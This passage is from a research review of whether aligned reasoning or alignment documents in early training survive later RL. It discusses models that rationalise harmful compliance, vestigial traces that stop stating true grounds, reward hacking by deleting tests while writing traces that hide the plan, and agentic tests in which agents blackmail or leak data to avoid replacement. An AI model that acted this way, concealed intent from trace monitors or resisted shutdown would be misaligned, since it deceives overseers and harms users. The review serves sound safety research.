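$$\log\frac{\pi_t(A)}{\pi_t(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} - \eta t\,(p_B - p_A)$$

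The starting odds are a constant, while the last term grows for as long as training continues. In the example, the aligned share is 18 per cent when ηt reaches 5, 4.7 per cent at 10 and 0.25 per cent at 20. Because ηt plays the role of 1/β, training for longer has the same effect as loosening the penalty, and the share at ηt = 5 matches the result for β = 0.2.

Other learning rules reach the same end at different speeds. Chen and colleagues analyse a simplified model that gives every pattern an adjustable score and follows the gradient of the expected reward with no penalty. The score of pattern k then changes at the rate

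$$\pi(k)\,\bigl(p_k - a\bigr)$$

where a is the overall accuracy. If the overall accuracy exceeds the success rate of every pattern except the best, the best one takes over quickly: the time until the others' combined share falls to ε grows no faster than 1/ε.

If the second-best pattern also beats the overall accuracy, the takeover can be extremely slow, and early data could matter in this case. Suppose that 90 per cent of a model's traces are aligned and succeed 60 per cent of the time, 9 per cent are careless and succeed 20 per cent of the time, and 1 per cent use the shortcut and succeed 90 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy is 56.7 per cent. At first, the aligned pattern's score rises about nine times as fast as the shortcut's because the model uses it much more often. Aligned traces become more common as the careless ones disappear, and the shortcut catches up only later. Someone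 who stopped the run early would see aligned reasoning grow stronger under RL and might conclude that it was safe. In this mathematical model, the delay can grow faster than exponentially as the best pattern's starting share shrinks, so if a developer makes shortcuts rare enough, a run of practical length might end before the takeover.

The same rule puts aligned traces at a disadvantage when they are less common than other equally successful traces. Suppose a terse style makes up 60 per cent of the traces and an aligned style 20 per cent, both succeeding 80 per cent of the time, while the remaining 20 per cent are guesses that succeed 30 per cent of the time. Both styles gain as guessing declines, but the terse style's score rises three times as fast because it is more common, so the aligned style loses ground to it despite succeeding just as often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level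 Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the loss of variety to the aim of maximising expected reward itself, and describes a KL penalty as merely opposing that pressure.

### Evidence that RL selects among patterns

Chen and colleagues also tested their account on real models. They trained models on arithmetic puzzles, long sums and difficult mathematics problems, and sorted the traces into patterns, such as checking every step or checking only at the end. To estimate how well each pattern worked, they gave the model the opening of a trace with that pattern and measured how often the continuation reached the right answer. After RL, the models used the more successful patterns more often, and in the long sums they converged heavily on the most successful one. In some cases, most clearly the arithmetic puzzles, each pattern's success rate barely changed, which gives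 some support to the assumption behind the harsher column of the table. However, all these patterns are ways of calculating, and none involves honesty or harm.

RL can cause this kind of reversal even when the pattern that becomes dominant is rare in the text-prediction data. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to find the product of a sequence of numbers, each either +1 or −1. A share p of the training examples worked through the sequence one number at a time, and the rest gave only the result. The models learned to produce the two formats in the same proportions as the training data. They answered correctly whenever they wrote out the steps, but could only guess when they didn't.

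When sequences had 50 numbers and a quarter of the examples were in the long format, a model that always chose the most likely next token still performed at chance after 12.8 million training sequences. After training switched to RL, accuracy quickly rose to 100 per cent and the typical answer grew from one step to 50.

The change is easiest to follow for an algorithm that keeps the right answers and retrains the model on them. Long answers are always right and short ones half the time, so each round doubles the odds of a long answer:

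$$p_{n+1} = \frac{2p_n}{1+p_n}$$

A format that begins at 5 per cent reaches 63 per cent after five rounds and 98 per cent after ten. The paper proves a version of this result for a simple linear model. It also reports similar behaviour in less artificial settings, including a 3-billion-parameter Llama model first trained on school mathematics problems with only 5 per cent of the worked reasoning left in. GRPO soon raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned on all of the reasoning.

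These experiments partly support the view that early data lasts, because RL had to draw the long format from what the model had already learned. But they also show that the original frequency may matter little. In the date parser example, each round of the same procedure would multiply the odds of aligned traces by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. Aligned traces would fall from 50 to 40 per cent after one round, as in the filter above, and to 1.7 per cent after ten if the success rates stayed the same. If early data had raised them from 5 to 50 per cent, about seven rounds would undo that increase.

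Rewarding only the answer also changes how models reason when nobody has planted competing formats. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) reports that many models trained this way drift towards a searching style, in which they list tentative approaches, revise intermediate steps and correct themselves. An aligned style therefore has to compete with habits that RL strengthens.

### Reasoning that outlives its purpose

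The words of a trace may survive even when RL has changed what produces the answer. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that many sentences in a trace are left over from earlier training, like vestigial organs. GRPO reinforces sentences that accompany success whether or not they contribute to it. Once the model can find the answer without a sentence, the reward does not particularly favor keeping or dropping it.

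The main evidence comes from a model that processed invented loan applications. It wrote out its reasoning and then recommended approval or rejection, and RL rewarded it for following a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants. The trained model followed the rule but wrote about irrelevant matters in its traces. Andy Arditi, who had worked on the original experiment, later made the model give its recommendation without reasoning first. Its recommendations matched the rule 99.5 per cent of the time with a trace and 73.6 per cent without one. The figure without a trace rose to 81.3 per cent with the request for reasoning removed from the prompt.

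The model had evidently learned to apply much of the rule without writing anything down. The essay attributes the remaining drop of 18 to 26 points to the unfamiliar format. The test doesn't establish that, because the loss of the trace could also have caused part of the drop.

The same research found that RL made the model mention the deciding factor more often under some rules and less often under others. When the rule was to approve applicants with a positive net income, mentioning income usually led the model to the rewarded answer before RL, so RL encouraged it. When the rule was to approve applicants with a negative net income, mentioning income usually led to the wrong answer, so RL favoured traces that ignored or downplayed income, even as the model learned to base its decisions on it. Whether the model stated its grounds depended on how strongly doing so correlated with reward early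 in training, and honesty itself was not rewarded.

This suggests that aligned traces could keep their style but stop being honest, which a simple test of persistence would miss. A model could go on writing that it has considered the user's interests, because such sentences once accompanied rewarded answers, while it decides on other grounds. How long the style lasts would depend on how heavily training penalizes extra text. In the discussion under the essay, a commenter argues that a length penalty would remove most vestigial reasoning, and the essay's author agrees that it probably would. The essay acknowledges that its explanation is partly speculative, and one loan experiment can't show how common the effect is.

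### Prompts that RL never visits

The formulas above treat each prompt separately, so they imply no change in the responses to a prompt that RL never uses, or for which it rewards every response equally. But a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt. An update that makes a certain kind of mathematical reasoning more likely can also change how the model responds when someone asks how to steal credit card details.

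In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) gave 313 harmful requests to publicly available reasoning models and to the safety-trained models they were built from. Attack success rates were below 5 per cent for the safety-trained models and rose to between 60 and 95 per cent after training on mathematics, science or code. Most of the reasoning models had gone through SFT, but Yong and Bach list two groups, UniReason and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, as trained only with RL.

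In a substantial share of the successful attacks, the reasoning traces include justifications for complying. When one model was asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, its trace suggested that the request might come from a security professional testing defences, though the prompt mentioned no such thing. Other traces described the request as hypothetical or meant for a story. Yong and Bach searched the thousand training examples behind one of the models, s1.1, for typical phrases of this sort and found none, so the behavior had emerged from training on ordinary problems.

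The models could still recognise harmful requests, but this recognition led to refusal less often. When asked directly, they classified 95 to 99 per cent of the requests as unsafe, and they also recognised the harm in more than 85 per cent of the traces where they rationalised compliance. Early data that mainly teaches a model which requests are dangerous could therefore leave lasting knowledge without producing safe behaviour.

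Because these are finished models whose developers used different data, the comparison can't isolate the cause. It also sets a low threshold for a successful attack, a score of 2 on a harmfulness scale of 1 to 5. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, ran a more controlled test and counted only a score of 5. They fine-tuned three base models with 8 to 20 billion parameters on about 20,000 mathematics problems, using either long traces followed by worked solutions or the same solutions without the traces. Attack success rose substantially in all three models after training with traces, and much less without them.

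Rationalisations such as "for educational purposes" appeared in 67.3 per cent of responses to harmful requests after fine-tuning with traces, compared with 31.0 per cent after fine-tuning without them and 6.3 per cent before fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues suggest that long traces teach a model to persist by looking for alternatives and working past obstacles, and on a harmful request the obstacle is the model's own tendency to refuse.

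This result is especially relevant to early data because the experiment started from a base model, whose refusals came from text prediction rather than later alignment training. Training on mathematics traces still weakened those refusals. But that training was SFT, so the evidence about RL is indirect. Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL on a new task usually changes a model less than SFT does, so RL alone could well weaken refusals less.

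The content of the reasoning also seems to matter. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "reasoning-induced misalignment" for a rise in harmful compliance after training that improves reasoning. They fine-tuned eight open models of roughly 1 to 47 billion parameters and had GPT-4.1 score the responses to harmful requests. Training on GSM8K raised the share of harmful responses by about 5 percentage points on average. Training on a version of the data that only required copying information from the prompt left that share essentially unchanged.

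They then had a language model edit a set of traces in two ways. One edit added habits that save effort, such as confirming a first impression without checking it or settling for part of what the user asked, and the other removed them. Training on the traces with these habits raised the rate of harmful responses in all eight models, by 14.9 points on average, as calculated from the individual results. Training on the cleaned traces lowered it in five of the eight, although the average still rose by 1.8 points because one model, Mixtral, got 29 points worse. The traces in both sets were of similar length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. An outcome reward may favour these habits when a first guess is usually right, but the experiment used SFT and didn't test that.

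In the most recent of these studies, *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about how general the effect is. They fine-tuned several instruction-tuned models on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning, and counted a case as reasoning-induced misalignment only if safety fell while reasoning held steady or improved. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters complied with 10.0 per cent of 300 harmful requests before fine-tuning and 20.3 per cent after. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the rate rose from 13.3 to 25.3 per cent.

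The effect, as defined above, did not appear in the 14-billion-parameter version, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B, or in the smallest Qwen model when it was trained on a different mathematics collection. Some of these models did not meet the definition because their reasoning got worse, so not all of these results are evidence that safety was unharmed. Still, harmful compliance did not rise at all in the Ministral model. The rate doubled in two models from one family, but that is also far from the near-total loss that Yong and Bach report.

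Zhu and colleagues examined the internal activity of the models that showed the effect. From this activity, a simple classifier could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests with 98 per cent accuracy, which agrees with Yong and Bach's finding that the models still recognise harm. A second classifier, which tried to predict whether the model would refuse, did no better after training than always guessing the more common outcome. These results led the researchers to identify the direction in the internal activity that separates refusal from compliance and penalise movement along it during fine-tuning, which restored safety in both models without lowering their reasoning scores.

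### When the reward and honesty agree

The argument for overwriting is weakest where aligned reasoning doesn't reduce the reward. Suppose hidden tests catch most special cases in the date parser, so shortcut traces succeed only 30 per cent of the time. With β = 0.2, the share of aligned traces now rises from 50 per cent to 66 per cent, or to 82 per cent if success rates are fixed. Changing only the grading makes the same algorithm and penalty strengthen aligned reasoning.

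*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) turns this point into a general theorem. The change in a model's safety under RL with verifiable rewards has an upper bound set by the covariance between safety and success, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. If they are independent, safety doesn't change. The reward-tilting formula gives the exact relation. Let s be 1 for an aligned trace and 0 for any other. The change in the share of aligned traces is

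$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(s,\,e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

In the original example, this is −11.1 divided by 111.6, a fall of 9.9 percentage points, which is the drop from 50 to 40 per cent. Many mathematics problems have no tempting shortcut, so their covariance may be close to zero.

However, the theorem describes the optimal model and treats each prompt separately. The paper gives a reward of zero outside the target tasks as an example of independence, and on those prompts the optimal model keeps its old behaviour. This assumes that training can change the model's responses to mathematics problems without changing its other responses. That is doubtful because the same parameters produce both, and the losses that Yong and Bach measured occurred on prompts outside the target tasks.

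The clearest conflict between reward and honesty is reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the grader without doing the task. Even then, an outcome reward doesn't penalise a model for admitting what it is doing. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes an OpenAI experiment in which a model could pass programming tasks by deleting the tests. When the developers rewarded only results, the model's traces no longer weighed the user's interests, but they stated this plan openly and briefly. When the developers also penalised traces that mentioned the plan, the model wrote long traces that appeared to attempt the problem, then still deleted the tests.

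Reward hacking might also spread to unrelated behaviour, as the loss of refusals does. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, found some broader misalignment in models that had learned to hack their rewards. A reply in the discussion of the post concedes that low rates of misalignment and fairly wide error bars make part of the results hard to interpret, so the work only modestly supports the idea that reward hacking erodes alignment elsewhere.

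The loss of safe behaviour on harmful requests may also be easy to reverse. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safety reasoning to the thousand ordinary examples used to train s1.1, and the resulting model refused more than 95 per cent of harmful requests with its reasoning ability intact. Fifty examples would seem too few to rebuild safe behaviour that had vanished completely, so the model may still have been able to recognise harm and needed only a little training to act on it.

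## The case that early data works by shaping later alignment training

If fifty examples can restore a model's refusals, early data may matter mainly for what it lets later training achieve. On the third view, a model learns from text prediction what good conduct is and why it is good, and later alignment training determines whether the model acts on that knowledge. The main proponents of this view are researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Most of their evidence comes from alignment documents, so it applies only indirectly to aligned traces.

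The argument starts from a weakness of demonstrations. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the coding agent on examples in which it repairs functions properly. These examples fit an agent that cares whether the user's code works, but they fit equally well an agent that has merely learned to avoid one kind of special case. An idealised learner choosing between two explanations, A and B, of the demonstrations D would follow Bayes' rule:

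$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}$$

When both explanations predict the demonstrations equally well, the last factor is 1 and the learner keeps its prior preference, which early data could supply. Real training doesn't calculate these odds, but the formula shows how identical fine-tuning could produce different models.

An experiment can separate this view from the claim that early data simply lasts. Let $m_{ab}$ be a model's rate of misbehaviour, where a is 1 if the model had the early data and b is 1 if it had later alignment training. The quantity

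$$I = (m_{01} - m_{11}) - (m_{00} - m_{10})$$

measures how much more the early data helps when alignment training follows. If early data lowers the rate from 60 to 50 per cent by itself, and from 40 to 5 per cent in models that also have alignment training, I is 25 percentage points. The third view predicts a large positive I. The first view needs only that early data helps in both cases.

### Identical fine-tuning, different values

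*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with a deliberately trivial example. A model spec is a developer's description of how a model should behave and, often, why. The method trains a model on synthetic documents that discuss the spec, then fine-tunes it on conversations that follow the spec.

Two specs listed the same preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a concern for affordability and the other by pro-American values. Two copies of the Llama 3.1-8B base model were each trained on documents about a different spec, then went through SFT on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the model trained on the affordability spec preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents and general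 instruction data, but not the cheese conversations, showed these values more weakly.

The third view predicts this pattern, which held on average over four training runs. This was also an easy case, because nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicted either explanation and the base model presumably had no strong prior about what a preference for cream cheese implies.

### Agents that learn they will be replaced

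Li and colleagues then tested for agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent does something unethical to protect itself or its goals. In the test, a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by, for example, leaking company data or endangering an employee.

The spec for this experiment explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the argument that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data were simple conversations with a single exchange, so any improvement in the agent had to carry over to a very different situation.

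| Model | Misaligned before training | After SFT on demonstrations with traces | After documents and SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The middle column shows results for a method based on the SFT stage of deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about its rules before it answers. It therefore measures the effect of introducing aligned traces only during SFT. Training on documents, followed by SFT without any traces, did better in both models. Li and colleagues suggest that developers might use documents to teach aligned reasoning without training on traces directly, which could help keep the traces monitorable.

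Unlike the Llama models in the cheese experiment, the Qwen models had already been instruction-tuned when they were trained on the documents. Midtraining normally comes before instruction tuning, so this result is less direct evidence about data used before a model is trained to be an assistant.

The advantage also depended on how much fine-tuning followed. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the SFT data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times less SFT data to reach comparable performance. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times less when the SFT examples had no traces, but about 10 times less when they did. At the largest amounts of SFT data, training with traces brought Qwen3-32B close to zero misalignment with or without the documents.

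Once both models are near zero, the test can't detect any remaining difference between them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence may mean their method doesn't scale to reasoning post-training that uses a lot of compute. These scaling results come from one training run per setting, and the later stage was always SFT rather than RL. The results suggest that early documents are most useful for behaviour that the later data barely covers. That would still be valuable, since developers can't demonstrate good conduct in every situation an agent might meet.

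### Whether reasons generalise better than actions

On the third view, early data should also explain why an action is right, because explanations should carry over to new situations better than examples of the action alone. Li and colleagues tested this with three specs built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the values behind them, and one added enough detailed subrules to match the length of the spec with values. They trained each model on documents about its spec, then ran SFT with traces.

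Adding either subrules or explanations to the rules reduced agentic misalignment. Explanations did more than subrules to prevent policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of policy misuse was 20 per cent with bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

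*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports larger differences. It describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from resorting to blackmail and similar acts. The researchers tested the models with honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a honeypot much like those in the tests and didn't misbehave. Misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

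They then generated responses with extra instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets up a model's role before the conversation begins. The most effective instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers removed these instructions before training, so the model learned only from the responses. In these responses, the assistant again declined the opportunity but discussed its ethical obligations more, and training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent. Some of the comparisons gave similar results when repeated with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

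An even more efficient dataset replaced honeypots with "difficult advice" conversations, in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to disrupt more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests different levels of approval for different levels of risk. About 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the effect of about 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts, which had reduced misbehaviour to roughly 1 per cent. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

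In the last step of making this dataset, Claude rewrote each response to more closely follow Anthropic's constitution, which describes Claude's values and character. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no training.

The results are strong evidence that a model learns more from an example than the choice it shows, but weaker evidence that the explanations made the difference. The extra instructions included honesty, openness and deference to humans as well as careful thought, and rewriting a response to fit the constitution could have improved any of these. A cleaner experiment would vary the explanation while keeping the action and the values fixed.

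Khursheed, Morris and Roger come closer to that experiment in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026). They trained copies of an open reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, on constitutions that gave the same rules with no reason, with the reason that the constitution required them, or with an underlying value as the reason. The type of reason made little difference, either before or after RL that rewarded breaking the rules. But the underlying value was loyalty to America, which the constitution used to justify even its rule against harming people. That reason is so remote from the harm itself that it may not be a fair test of moral explanation. They also did only one training run per constitution.

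*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) agrees with the Anthropic researchers and suggests why explanations might generalise. It draws on the persona selection model, the theory that training picks out one of the many characters a language model can portray. On this theory, the statement "I am risk-averse" is evidence about the whole character, while a rule of the form "whenever X, I do Y" covers only situation X. This would be a reason to prefer aligned traces that express a general concern for the user over traces that only apply a rule to the case at hand.

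However, the "reasoning" in Kutasov and colleagues' SFT data consists of explanations that users would see, not reasoning traces. They turned off extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before answering, for all of the datasets that compare actions with reasons. Such explanations can justify a choice without showing how the model reached it.

The training may still affect how a model deliberates. In one sample from the blackmail test, a model trained on the advice data considered five options before acting. It rejected using an executive's affair as leverage and decided to accept its own shutdown because the company had approved it properly. The sample suggests that a model can apply what it has learned from advising others to its own choices. However, a single transcript can't show how often this happens or whether the written reasons caused the decision.

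### Documents and stories with inner monologue

Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came mainly from pretraining. Most of the alignment training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations without tools, which gave the model little guidance on how to act as an agent. In a dramatic scenario, it may have fallen back on expectations about how an AI would behave, drawn from pretraining text that included science fiction. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that a scaled-down version of the usual alignment training reduced misbehaviour only slightly and soon stopped helping.

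The researchers therefore tried to change what the model expected of AIs. They trained base models on documents about the constitution, written as blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other formats, and on fictional stories about AIs that follow it. Tice and colleagues similarly used alignment documents in pretraining. With a large collection that emphasised stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't written to address blackmail.

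Some of the stories include inner monologue. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 12,000 of these (30 million tokens), in which the narrator describes how an AI character makes decisions and handles difficult situations. The character might set boundaries, keep its self-criticism in proportion or stay calm in a hard conversation. Adding the stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other honeypot misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

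These stories are the closest this work comes to putting aligned traces in early data, because the model learns to predict a character's deliberation as well as its actions. But the narrator describes the deliberation from outside, while a trace would be in the model's own voice. The researchers are unsure why the stories helped. They think the emphasis on psychological health mattered, but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. Testing the same stories with and without the deliberation would show how much it contributed.

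The fall in blackmail also partly supports the first view. After training on the documents, the models had only a small amount of SFT on general chat transcripts, none of it aimed at the constitution or at blackmail, yet $m_{00}-m_{10}$ (in the notation above) is already 46 percentage points. Early data therefore had much of its effect without specialised alignment training, which we wouldn't expect under a strict version of the third view. However, the general transcripts came from Anthropic's production data and may have contained some alignment examples, so the later training may not have been entirely neutral.

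### Four snapshots through harmlessness RL

To find out whether these gains last through RL, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller, Haiku-class Claude model:

- One had only SFT on general chat and agent data, mostly ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding.
- One had the constitution documents, then the same general SFT.
- One had the documents, then high-quality SFT data on harmlessness.
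- One had the documents, then SFT on questions about the model's own values and beliefs.

All four then went through the same kind of RL while the researchers measured their behaviour. According to Anthropic, the versions that started out more aligned stayed ahead throughout, both in avoiding misconduct and in acting admirably. Kutasov and colleagues go further, concluding that the documents interact positively with RL to produce a qualitatively better model.

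Keeping a lead is also consistent with the first view, since a model can stay ahead without early data making later training more effective. Comparing the first two versions isolates the effect of the documents, but no version had the harmlessness SFT without the documents. The experiment therefore can't measure I for the documents and the SFT, or show whether each makes the other more effective.

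More importantly for reasoning models, the RL used environments that targeted harmlessness, so it rewarded the behaviour that the documents had taught. RL on mathematics or code would neither reward nor penalise that behaviour, or would work against it where shortcuts earn reward. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods can't replace good RL training, and they don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to hack its rewards in environments that encourage it.

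Results from production models don't fill the gap. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test, and these models presumably went through extensive RL on capabilities. But Anthropic changed its alignment data, RL environments and rewards over the same period, and it trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. It is therefore unclear from the scores which change was responsible, or whether the early documents had any lasting effect of their own.

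Kutasov and colleagues also changed the later training stage itself, adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to harmlessness environments that had consisted of simple chat. Performance on the honeypots then improved faster during RL, even though the tools were never useful for the task. Early documents may therefore help partly by adding variety, which a developer could also add later.

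### The Gemini 3 Flash trial

Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team tried similar methods on Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a short list of positive traits and used it to generate midtraining documents about a Gemini with those traits, as well as single-exchange conversations in which the assistant displayed the traits. The tests were unlike the training data. In one, the model played a therapist whose client had escalating delusions. Others used agents under pressure to break rules, an agentic misalignment scenario, and an automated auditor that spent five turns trying to provoke a violation.

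SFT on the conversations improved results on every alignment test, though sometimes only mildly. Midtraining helped on most of the tests, often adding to the gains from SFT. General capability scores stayed mostly flat in the final models. The trial therefore supports combining the two stages, although SFT helped more consistently.

The team spent many weeks on midtraining without positive results, and earlier attempts often damaged the model's capabilities severely. They suspect part of the problem was starting from a model that had already been post-trained, because midtraining could erase its basic chat skills. Lost skills can also make safety results misleading, because on some tests an agent that no longer knows how to call a tool looks the same as one that refuses to use it for harm. Starting from a pretrained model seemed to help, as did mixing ordinary data into SFT.

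The team also found that patterns harmless in one example can cause problems when repeated across a dataset. In an early attempt to teach good judgement about when to act, they wrote examples in which the assistant asked for clarification when requests were vague. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" They built a tool that uses a language model to find and count recurring patterns.

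Removing overused patterns had limited effects. Filtering out responses that began by validating the user's emotions reduced such openings from 26 to 20 per cent of the model's responses. Filtering out responses that began with a direct verdict on the user's premise reduced those openings from 52 to 41 per cent. Neither change affected how often the model confirmed a client's delusions.

Midtrained models also learned to state the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. This fits the idea that early data supplies knowledge that later training must turn into behavior. But the team didn't put the finished models through RL, so the trial doesn't show whether the traits would persist.

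### When later training conflicts with the early data

In the Bayesian picture, early data settles which explanation a learner favours only while the later evidence is ambiguous, so very little conflicting data could overturn even a strong early preference. Suppose a learner starts with odds of 99 to 1 that it should follow a charter rather than seek profit. It then sees a choice that a profit-seeker would make 90 per cent of the time and a charter-follower 10 per cent. Each example like this divides the odds by nine, so three of them reduce the charter's probability to 12 per cent.

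In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues found a similar weakness in real models. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading runs, either by following a charter about qualifications and fair shares of work or by choosing the cheapest crew. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on documents about charter-following dispatchers. They then ran SFT on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same choice.

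When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. A second model, trained on documents about profit, chose profit 92 per cent of the time after the same SFT. This reproduces the cheese result at a much larger scale. But when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured profit, the rate at which the first model followed the charter fell from 90 to 13 per cent. That model retained its knowledge of the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as readily as before.

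Early data also helped less than expected with rules that the SFT examples left out. After SFT that demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two clauses instead of giving worked demonstrations of them. In a separate experiment with an invented programming language, compliance with the rules missing from SFT fell during fine-tuning.

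Baines and colleagues also replaced SFT with GRPO in a Gemma model, again using cases where both motives led to the same correct answer. With SFT, midtraining on the charter had raised the share of charter choices by 34 percentage points. With RL and no reasoning trace, it raised the share by only 8 points, and all the models came to favour profit slightly. This may be because finding the lowest price is easier than applying several clauses in order, so following the profit motive earned the reward more reliably. When the model wrote traces, midtraining on the charter had produced a moderate gain before RL, and this gain shrank only slightly over 256 steps of RL.

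Those traces show that measuring persistence by style can be misleading. The model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes in phrases it had seen only in midtraining, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

Associations from pretraining may also limit the effect of early data. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. They hoped that a model with this belief could learn to hack its rewards without becoming misaligned in other ways. After training, the model described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged.

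The model then trained with GRPO on coding problems with faulty tests and learned to hack. It became more misaligned than models that had learned to hack without the documents, with runs scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined misalignment score, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Putting the same message in the prompt during RL prevented the wider misalignment in models without the documents.

Another set of documents worked as intended. They described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, an association the original model didn't have. When a model trained on these documents learned to hack during RL, it judged actions by their consequences much more often. Neither the documents nor RL had this effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can steer what RL teaches when they create a new association, but may fail to override an old one. This explanation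 is plausible but not established, because they tested only one base model and one RL environment.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young et al., 2026) adds modest support for steering. The team taught a 120-billion-parameter model to associate unsafe behaviour with an invented marker, which limited how far the behaviour spread after both SFT and RL. The effect didn't carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion parameters, and a suitable training prompt worked at least as well.

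### What this implies for aligned traces

Aligned traces could work better than documents in some respects. A trace combines an explanation with a demonstration, and the charter experiments suggest that early data is less effective when it only describes a rule. Traces are also in the model's own voice. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on constitution documents gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. First-person traces might help close it, though no experiment here tests that.

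When Kutasov and colleagues converted their constitution documents into chat format, the models recalled the facts less well, so a trace in a chat template may be a poor way to teach a developer's rules. Traces also bring more risk of unwanted habits. If every trace includes a discussion of possible harms, a model may learn to discuss them even on an arithmetic problem, much like the Gemini model that asked for clarification of 1+1. RL under a length limit could then remove the habit.

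The third view also implies that a developer should look for an effect after later alignment training, not only right after RL. Aligned traces might leave a model no safer immediately after RL on mathematics and code, yet allow a small amount of alignment training to make it much safer than an otherwise identical model trained without them. A developer who tested only at that earlier point would wrongly conclude that the traces had no lasting effect. To detect this effect, the developer would need to give both models the same alignment training after RL and compare them at several amounts, because a large amount might bring both close to zero misbehaviour and hide the difference.

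## Does seeded safety reasoning survive RL that carries no safety reward?

Zhao and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether aligned traces persist through RL that never rewards safety. They trained small base models from the Qwen3 family on about 200 million tokens of safety reasoning and documents, then ran GRPO on only general prompts. The midtrained models stayed much safer than base models that went through the same RL, which supports the view that early data has lasting effects. But the RL was brief and put little pressure on safe behaviour, and the base models had no earlier safety training to lose.

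### From prompts to training text

The 185,000 prompts come from public collections. The largest are Alpaca, with 52,000 ordinary instructions, and BeaverTails, a safety dataset, with 43,000 prompts. About 77 per cent of the prompts are labelled "safe". Only 98,000 come from the instruction, chat and mathematics collections, so roughly 44,000 of the safe prompts must come from safety datasets. These probably help a model tell harmful questions from harmless ones on similar subjects. A quarter of the unsafe prompts disguise the request with a jailbreak, such as role-play or coded language.

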